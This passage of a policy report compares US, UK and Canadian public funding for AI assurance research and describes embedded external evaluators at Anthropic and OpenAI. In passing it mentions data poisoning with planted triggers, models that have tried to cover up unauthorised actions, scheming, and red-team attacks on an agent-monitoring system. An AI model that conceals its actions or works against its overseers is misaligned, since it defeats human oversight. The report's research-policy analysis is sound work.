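The economic case for public funding differs among the three programs. AIQ resembles Project A in the sepsis example, because a general theory of guarantees would help every developer. CLARA belongs to what Delaney and colleagues called safety by design, which they expected companies to neglect. With SABER, the armed forces want to know whether their own equipment works, and nobody else can realistically test it under battlefield conditions, so the case for funding it doesn't depend on a theory of market failure.

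DARPA's interests overlap more with those of companies in a $1.8 million award to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University. Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes their work on benchmarks that could help guarantee the robustness and accuracy of large language models. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their own models more accurate, but they have less reason to pay for a benchmark that works on every company's model.

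In 2023, NSF launched its own assurance programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with money from Open Philanthropy. The $20 million programme funded foundational research on machine-learning systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. It was temporary, with only two proposal deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024.

NSF's role in AI Forge does not directly replace its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which let researchers propose any approach to a broad scientific question and expect other scientists to review it. AI Forge teams have to choose from problems drawn up with security agencies, and a council picks the winners. NSF expects the results to benefit national security first and "ultimately, all Americans". This is plausible for methods such as tracing an agent's mistakes, which banks could use as well as armies. But neither of AI Forge's lists of problems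 has an obvious place for research on why a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients.

### Does AI Forge complement industry?

DARPA promises to complement commercial research, not duplicate it. It mainly argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. In DARPA's launch announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge instead argues that some problems need both companies, which have enormous models and computing power, and universities, which have deep research and train future talent.

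The difference affects how much say companies should have. It seems odd to ask companies to help choose a problem they neglect, but DARPA has to offer them something they want if the research is impossible without their models.

DARPA's accounts of how much influence the companies had also differ somewhat. Its request to universities says that the challenges "were defined during a workshop" with the eight companies and the agencies' AI chiefs. Its report on the challenges lists the workshop as one of several sources, alongside the AI Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors, and guidance from DARPA, NSF and CAISI. In both accounts, the companies took part in reaching the consensus.

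DARPA has good reason to consult AI companies, because much of their research is secret and without their advice it might pay a university to solve a problem that a company has already solved. Companies also know which weaknesses appear only in the most capable models.

But companies can gain from the choice of problems because they will be able to use the results for free. DARPA tells them that taking part will increase their credibility in national security, let them draw on top university researchers and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Universities that answered DARPA's first request also had to accept that company representatives in the forum might read their submissions. A company might therefore call a problem neglected even if it would eventually have paid for the work itself.

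The conflict of interest is worst for the challenges that will produce tests. Officials may one day use a robustness benchmark to decide whether to buy a company's model, so the company would prefer a test that its model passes. Its engineers may still give good advice on how to design one. It would be safer to let companies suggest ways that models fail, and leave the choice of tests and pass marks to people who don't sell models. GovSignals lists the programme's government sponsors and universities but no companies, and it doesn't identify the members of the council that picks the winners. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much influence the companies still have.

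The programme covers interpretability and robustness, which were the second and third largest categories in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers. This overlap doesn't settle whether the programme duplicates company research, and its details suggest some differences. A developer has little need for a method that finds the cause of a failure without looking inside the model, because the developer can look inside, but a government customer may need such a method. The case for a difference is weaker for defences against attackers who adapt, since banks and software companies face such attackers every day and will pay for protection.

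AI Forge differs less from industry in its time horizon. Its projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have scaled back the long effort to understand neural networks completely, and a series of one-year projects is poorly suited to taking it over. Kratsios and Vought, by contrast, recommend more research grants of five years or longer. DARPA might answer that AI changes too fast for five-year plans, which is a fair point about tests of current models but less convincing for basic theory.

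DARPA hopes to reduce the risk of these problems enough for frontier developers to start investing in them, so that they don't remain the government's responsibility forever. If companies are doing the same research in 2028, it could be because AI Forge succeeded or because they would have done it anyway. To tell the two apart, DARPA would need a record of what companies were working on before each cycle began. DARPA asserts in its report that industry neglects all 15 challenges, but it doesn't compare any of them with existing company research. DARPA could ask the eight companies for that comparison, in confidence, before it chooses the next set of problems.

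## What do other governments fund?

Britain gives its AI Security Institute more money than the United States gives NIST for all its AI work, and Britain has persuaded AI companies to help pay outside researchers. Canada runs a smaller programme with close ties to Britain's. Both countries fund research on some of the same subjects as AI Forge, but their ministers talk about public trust and economic growth as well as national security.

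### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK technology ministry's research plans allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). At the exchange rate OpenAI used for a British grant in early 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, roughly seven times CAISI's budget this year. Both institutes also test models for their governments, so neither budget is purely for research.

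DSIT set the £60 million to keep the institute running at its current level. In October 2026 the finance minister added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends the new money evenly over the three years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year.

The institute also gets a larger share of British public funding for AI than NIST gets in the United States. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, with explainable AI among its priorities. The institute's original budget for those years was £240 million, equal to 15% of that amount. NIST gets about 1.3% of federal funding for AI research. The comparison is rough, because UKRI also pays for AI research from its general budgets and the American total includes defence.

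Even so, the October package put more money into using AI for security than into checking AI. It included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £130 million for AI-assisted cyber defence.

The government's reasons for funding the institute have shifted. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) explains that ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to put more weight on security, including national security. HM Treasury now adds an economic reason, arguing that the country will gain from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. The institute still worries about whether anyone can control future models. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according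 to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The institute does much of its research itself. It employs more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. Government researchers therefore have an advantage over most university teams, although they still depend on companies' cooperation.

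The UK's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the government justified the fund on grounds of national security, public confidence and wider use of AI. According to the institute's *Grants* page, universities and non-profits in any country could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and a member of the institute's staff would help each shortlisted team improve its application. Teams could expect a decision about ten weeks after first applying.

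Applicants also had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This requirement tests additionality directly but relies on the applicants' word, so the fund's exclusion of companies is probably a better safeguard.

An earlier grant scheme funded 20 projects on systemic safety, which concerns how AI could disrupt financial markets, healthcare or energy grids once people depend on it. This is close to post-deployment research, which has no obvious equivalent in AI Forge.

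### The Alignment Project

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

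By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and investors, and the technology companies Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives no amounts for the other companies.

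The AI Security Institute funded 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It chose them from a shortlist of 101, after researchers at 466 institutions sent in more than 800 applications. The institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two problems, and applicants had to address one of them. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, which Delaney and colleagues called control. The second is how to design systems that don't try to do anything dangerous.

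The winners come from a much wider range of fields than computer science. Three examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember, since a designer can make it forget things in a way that no employer could with a person.
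- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With current methods, developers can't predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on.

Only some of this work is assurance in the strict sense. A more predictable training method would help a developer argue that a model is safe, but a new kind of AI system would itself need assurance. Companies also work on this problem, so if the fund adds something, it is by supporting different approaches.

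OpenAI defends the fund on these grounds in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of computing power. It accepts that they have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, and says independent teams should explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. This resembles Nelson's argument. OpenAI's contribution is small for the company, however. It would pay for about a year of AI use by a dozen of its own researchers, at the median rate and list prices the company has reported.

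OpenAI and Anthropic have offered another British project, the new biosecurity laboratory, up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about 36 times OpenAI's cash contribution to the Alignment Project. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the difference suggests that companies give more readily when a public project will use their products.

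It matters whether the companies that contribute to the fund also influence which projects it chooses. OpenAI says its money doesn't affect selection and only allows the fund to support more proposals that experts have already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI joined as the institute was announcing the winners. Amazon and Anthropic backed the fund from the start, so the timing isn't evidence that they had no influence.

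Some of the fund's advisers have potential conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, and another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction, and it had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

The fund's future has become less certain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Theorists who moved into alignment because of the first round may now need other funding to continue.

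### Safeguarded AI and the search for guarantees

Britain's most ambitious assurance programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government agency that funds risky research. ARIA wanted to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It argued that researchers had put very little effort into this because they thought it impossible or impractical.

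Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. An ordinary test would run it through many days of past demand and count the failures. The Safeguarded AI approach needs three things instead:

1. A mathematical model of the grid, including uncertain factors such as the weather.
2. A specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
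3. A certificate, which is evidence that the AI system meets the specification and that a small, trusted program can check.

One classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system reaches a stable state. Let *x* be the gap between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose the controller halves this gap every second. Take *V*(*x*) = *x*². After one second, *V* is (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4, so *V* falls unless *x* is zero. This proves that the gap shrinks from any starting point, including those that nobody tested.

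A real grid is too complicated for anyone to write such a function by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find certificates. Nobody has to trust the network, because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model, so if the engineers forgot that two power lines can fail together, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Ammann recognises that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

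ARIA originally planned to use these methods to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA (2025) was still recruiting teams for this. It paid up to five of them to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and it intended to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning.

ARIA cancelled the award shortly before the deadline. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had improved faster than expected. He thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would "come online soon by default", and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

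This is an unusually clear case of a government applying the additionality test to its own spending. Dalrymple had come to think that industry would probably do the work anyway. However, he based this on the general trend in model capabilities and did not compare the work with specific projects at the companies.

ARIA had also hoped that a working gatekeeper would persuade governments to allow powerful AI to be used only behind one, but it gave up this aim. Ammann now thinks an international agreement on this is less likely to come in time. The £18 million went into an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to write and check proofs. ARIA also changed the programme's main application from physical systems, such as grids, to cybersecurity.

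ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a later call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. This is at least twice the most that an AI Forge team can receive. Teams funded under the later call work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

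This approach has a good precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. But proofs took far more work as systems grew, and ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work.

The new plan is more practical than the old one, but closer to what companies do. Anthropic has its own project to verify software with AI, and businesses will pay for secure code. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's free toolkit to train the next generation of models in formal reasoning. He calls this a win for both sides, since better models would make the tools more useful. A public assurance programme would then also help companies make their models more capable.

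The programme has moved away from AI assurance in another way. The gatekeeper would have checked what other AI systems did, while most current cybersecurity work checks software that AI helped to write. A proof that a firewall works, for example, does not show whether the model that wrote it would give safe medical advice.

Some of the remaining research has much less commercial appeal, because no company could capture much of the value of a good answer. Ammann asks how a regulator could accept a company's proof without seeing its trade secrets, and how the regulator could be sure that the proof applies to the system in use. Another question is how people with different views of acceptable risk should agree on a specification.

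### Support for an assurance industry

The British government also wants more firms to sell assurance, mainly for the sake of economic growth. In its 2025 roadmap for the industry, it promised an £11 million fund for new assurance tools and a group to work towards professional standards.

The sum is half what ARIA is spending on eight cybersecurity projects. It will do more for assurance research if it funds studies of which methods work than if it mostly helps firms develop and market products.

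### Canada and the problem of rare failures

Canada's contribution is small but more directly about assurance. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) added to the Alignment Project. Each gets computing power and C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. CIFAR runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which now has 16 projects.

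Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once every million requests. A tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce 100 such answers in that time.

If the failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests with no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a developer would need around three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Statisticians have better tools for rare events, such as testing more of the risky cases and then correcting for the oversampling. Jiang argues that people who evaluate language models don't use such tools enough. A good method would also let outsiders compare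 different companies' models.

The other three projects deal with related problems:

- Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, a subject that both Delaney and colleagues and Kraprayoon expected companies to neglect.
- Linglong Kong at Alberta wants to know whether retraining can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave in use, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.
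- Yonatan Kahn at Toronto is using simulated physics data, where researchers know the true answer, to test what models really learn.

Canada's AI minister justified the spending by citing trust, long-term economic resilience and Canada's position as a leader in responsible AI. CIFAR has also started research networks on AI-generated evidence in court and on inequality between languages, two topics that would not fit easily into a programme run for military and intelligence agencies.

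### How the programmes compare with AI Forge

The sums in the table overlap and shouldn't be added together, because ARIA and CIFAR are both among the Alignment Project's funders.

| Programme | Sum | Period | Topics | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, core budget | £240 million, before the extra £120 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Testing and research on advanced AI | Security, and growth that depends on it |
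| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened in March 2025 | Misuse, safeguards, critical systems | National security, public confidence |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First grants in February 2026 | Alignment and control | Safety, trust and wider use of AI |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | Formal verification | Resilience and economic benefit |
| CIFAR's Alignment Project grants | C$1 million | One year, possibly two | Rare failures, groups of agents, retraining, how models learn | Trust, economic resilience |

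Britain's reasons for funding alignment research are hard to separate. When he announced the alignment grants, its AI minister called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI. If he is right, companies would profit from the research too, which makes it less obvious why the public should pay for it. The best answer is that trust in AI is a public good for the whole industry.

Companies also play different roles in the two countries. In the United States, eight frontier developers helped define AI Forge's problems. In Britain, companies help pay for the Alignment Project, and the largest known corporate donor says it has no influence over which grants are chosen. The British arrangement is better protected against companies steering research towards tests they can pass. But it may be worse at discovering what companies have already solved in secret, and its donors can stop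 giving.

In all three countries, most of the money spent outside government goes to universities. Universities lead 16 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists for Safeguarded AI. Non-profits, independent researchers and a small company are among those leading the rest. Companies are more involved in the programme's later stages. A start-up, HASH, leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, and ARIA accepts cybersecurity proposals from businesses as well as academics. The biggest difference between Britain and the United States is how much research their own civil servants do.

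The Alignment Project is also much more open to foreign researchers. It funded researchers in eight countries, including teams at Yale, MIT and Stanford, while AI Forge accepts only US universities. Since anyone can use published assurance methods, each government has a reason to let the others pay for them, just as rival companies do. A shared fund is one way to address this, though Britain had to organise it and the United States government isn't a backer.

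## Which assurance problems do commercial incentives neglect?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by claiming that the problems it addresses have no immediate commercial payoff, "are not the primary focus of private industry" and therefore lack funding. That claim is true of some assurance problems and mostly false of others. Companies have little reason to measure very rare failures, to study harm that several companies' agents cause together, or to look for slow effects on users. They have more reason to deal with poisoned training data and to get their own products certified. They already work hard on interpretability, on training models to behave as intended, and on preventing misuse.

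### What researchers would fund first

A neglected problem deserves public money only if it is important and research can make progress on it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about both. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of well-known papers in the field, and 53 took part. Each respondent chose subjects they knew from a list of 105 research areas and rated them from 1 to 5 on two scales:

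- Importance: would solving the problem significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage?
- Tractability: would an extra $10 million over two years lead to significant, measurable progress?

Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25. These areas came top:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings of importance |
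|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

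The exact order means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, that area would have fallen to third place. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated that area. Respondents were also mostly judging the value of their own specialities.

Tests for dangerous abilities made up six of the top ten areas, and research on how AI agents interact also did consistently well. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. They involve either security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain behind a model, or a deep understanding of how models reason. AI Forge pays a team at most $1.5 million, which looks far too little for these problems.

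However, a high score is not evidence of neglect, because leading companies already run several of the kinds of test in the table. O'Brien and colleagues still recommend paying for independent versions, which makes sense if the problem is distrust of the companies' results.

### Very rare failures

Statisticians call the calculation behind CIFAR's one-in-a-million example the rule of three: if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The tester needs more tests if any of them fail:

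| Failures seen | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

A large company could afford three million short tests, but making them resemble real use is harder. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and that the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 500 of those. The overall failure rate is then two in a million. If the unusual requests are as common in the tests as in real use, the company will test 3,000 of them and should expect six failures. But if they are only a tenth as common, it will test 300 and has a 55% chance of seeing no failures. It would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below one in a million.

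A tester who knows about the unusual requests can do much better by asking only those. If 3,000 of them produced no failures, that would show that such requests contribute less than one failure per million requests overall. But the tester has to know that these requests are dangerous and how common they are. The developer can estimate how common they are from its records of real conversations, which outsiders rarely see.

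Companies have a weak commercial incentive to study how often AI models fail, because the worst failures would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, and a better way to estimate failure rates would help every developer equally. Companies test their models a great deal, but mostly to find out whether a model can or will do something dangerous. One example is enough to show that it can, whereas estimating a failure rate requires a careful sample.

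Companies do have one reason to pay for better estimates. *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities, points out that measuring risk more precisely would reduce the need for large safety margins. A developer that could prove a low failure rate might therefore be able to release a model with fewer restrictions. For now, the clearest funding for such estimates is public. CIFAR pays for Jiang's project on rare failures, and one of the first AI Forge challenges included estimating the risk of rare catastrophes.

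### Failures that build up over many steps

Suppose the agent that left a military base without fuel took 1,000 steps before anyone noticed. An investigator could rerun it 20 times from step 500. If the base runs out of fuel in nearly every rerun, the mistake came before step 500, and if it rarely does, the mistake came after. Halving the range each round would narrow 1,000 steps to one in about ten rounds, or 200 reruns.

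This works only if a single mistake caused the failure, but two small errors may do harm only in combination. The investigator also has to restore everything as it was at step 500, including other people's replies and the state of other software, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime. This method also requires a complete record, so DARPA wants tools that watch agents continuously and keep records an investigator can verify.

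Someone also has to protect the records from the agent, since models have already tried to cover up unauthorised actions. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Commercial incentives to monitor AI agents and investigate their failures are fairly good, because customers are the first to suffer from those failures. Apollo Research and Transluce, two organisations that test AI models, already offer tools for monitoring agents or analysing what they did. But developers often withhold information from customers that an investigator needs, such as a model's full written reasoning, partly because rivals could use it to train their own models. A public programme could develop methods that work without this information, as AI Forge intends to do,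 or a government could make access to it a condition of buying the model.

### Poisoned data and uncertain origins

A poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that an attacker planted in its training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more data, but poisoning them did not take more documents. If 250 malicious documents were hidden among a billion, a spot check of a million chosen at random would probably find none of them.

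Testing the finished model is also difficult, because the trigger could be almost any phrase. DARPA therefore wants methods that limit how much any small part of the data can influence a model. One known method splits the data into, say, 1,001 parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. If 250 bad documents corrupt 250 of the models, they can reduce the winner's lead by at most 500 votes, so any answer that wins by more than 500 is safe. But each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data, which would make a large language model much worse. Getting a similar guarantee without that loss is an open problem.

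Provenance, the record of where a system's parts came from, is more of an engineering problem. A hospital that receives an update to its sepsis model needs to know what it is now running and what has changed. Developers can sign files digitally, and testers can compare how the old and new versions answer the same questions. A signature shows that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, but not that the file was harmless when signed. Provenance is getting harder to record because AI agents now write some of the code and training data for other systems.

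Developers have a commercial reason to keep poisoned data out of their own models, since it would make their products faulty. Anthropic's part in the 2025 study also shows some willingness to publish on the problem. The incentive to build shared defences is weaker, because a company that publishes a list of malicious websites protects its rivals too. Companies that adapt someone else's model can also inherit faults they cannot trace. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated supply-chain integrity as highly important but thought that $10 million would not achieve much.

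### Agents that belong to different owners

An agent that buys medical supplies for a hospital may negotiate with a supplier's agent, which deals with a shipping company's agent. Each owner can test its own agent and find nothing wrong, yet the three together may run up prices or pass along a false report until a ward runs out of gloves. If ten companies each have three agents, there are 405 pairs of agents with different owners. To test any pair properly, two companies must cooperate, though they may be rivals or on opposite sides of a deal. Groups of three or more add many more combinations, and every update to an agent creates new ones.

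Companies have little commercial incentive to study failures that arise when agents from different companies interact. Blame for these failures is hard to assign, and the loss may fall on someone, such as a patient, who has no contract with any of the companies. A company can make its own agent more careful, but it cannot control the other companies' agents. The main exception to this neglect is Google DeepMind's work on cooperation between agents.

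Public funders pay for some of this work, but their projects only partly fit the commercial problem. DARPA wants groups of agents to keep working after an attacker has taken over some of them. That should help with agents that pass on false information, and DARPA also mentions incentives that are hard to manipulate. But a military group of agents usually has one commander and one aim, whereas in a market the result may be bad even if every agent works exactly as its owner intended. CIFAR's project on game theory is closer to that problem, but the grant is small. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding places to test how agents interact, and think less than $10 million would be enough to start.

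### What happens to people after release

Effects on users are hard to measure because people choose how much to use a product. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. The usual solution is to give the product, or one of its features, to a random half of a group and compare the halves.

Detecting small effects requires very large trials. Suppose 1% of people have a mental health crisis in a given year and a chatbot raises that to 1.1%. Among 500 million users, that would mean 500,000 extra crises. But a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no ordinary university grant would pay for a trial that large. A company can include that many people in a test of a new feature without most of them noticing, though this raises questions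 about consent.

Smaller trials can measure less extreme outcomes. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT and answered questions about loneliness and dependence. Anthropic has also studied how people use Claude, so companies don't ignore the subject completely. But they have little commercial reason to do this research, except where a problem such as inaccuracy drives customers away, and anyone harmed can use the findings against them in court.

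AI safety researchers have contributed to the neglect too. O'Brien and colleagues left social research off their list of 105 areas in order to concentrate on technical work. Their measure of importance would also give little weight to an effect that made millions of people slightly worse off without killing anyone. *Singapore Consensus*, by contrast, treats forecasting the effects of AI on society as one of the main goals of risk assessment.

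Public money reaches some sectors, including hospitals through ARPA-H and the courts through CIFAR. It has done little to make up for the shortage of research on ordinary users, and AI Forge wasn't designed to address that shortage.

### Tests that people can compare

*Singapore Consensus* sets out the best case for expecting companies to solve some assurance problems together. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote it with more than 100 people from 11 countries who attended a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Participants included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and researchers from China, all speaking for themselves and not their employers.

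Song and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain from sharing research even with its competitors. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash hurts confidence in flying. For AI, Song and colleagues suggest sharing ways to verify claims about a system, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and thresholds at which a risk requires action.

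The comparison with aircraft makers is encouraging but somewhat generous to AI companies, because Boeing and Airbus have to satisfy regulators who can ground their planes. Companies can also have a common interest without agreeing on who pays.

Comparable tests are also technically difficult to develop. Song and colleagues point out that simple choices in an experiment's design can greatly change what it seems to reveal about an AI system's values. Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 2% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once has a 2% chance of seeing one, but a tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Two companies with equally safe models could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of about nine.

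Testers also need access to models that are still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the final version shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the danger arose much earlier. Apollo would benefit from more access, but the point is sound, because a model can do harm inside a company long before any customer uses it.

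### Outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies began to give outsiders more access in 2026. In an early pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require the team to remove certain kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built.

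METR's first big report from inside Anthropic tested those terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also thought that AI caused most of the acceleration.

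Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is another example of the appropriability problem, since rivals could also use the facts that would best convince outsiders.

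The access still gave outsiders information they could not have obtained otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with the power to veto reports might have been tempted to block this one.

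OpenAI's programme is more restricted. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with four organisations. The table gives the main terms.

| Organisation | What it will study at OpenAI | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
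| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | The first phase covers one large training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

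Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

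In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concludes that the organisations are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the company has not yet kept Altman's promise.

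The companies still choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. METR took no payment from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies cover computing costs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. That view is hard to dispute, and it is unusual for a company to argue against its own arrangement.

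None of this yet allows companies to be compared. The organisations at OpenAI are studying different questions from one another and from those in METR's first report on Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but also prevent the same people from judging two companies by the same standard. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told reporters that repeatable tests matter as well as access. NIST is well suited to developing those tests because it doesn't sell models.

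### Certification for medicine, aviation and defence

When the law requires a certificate, a company that wants to sell its product has to pay for the evidence. This is a stronger incentive than reputation, but it usually applies to one product for one use. A company has less reason to fund methods that would help certify any AI system, because every competitor would benefit too.

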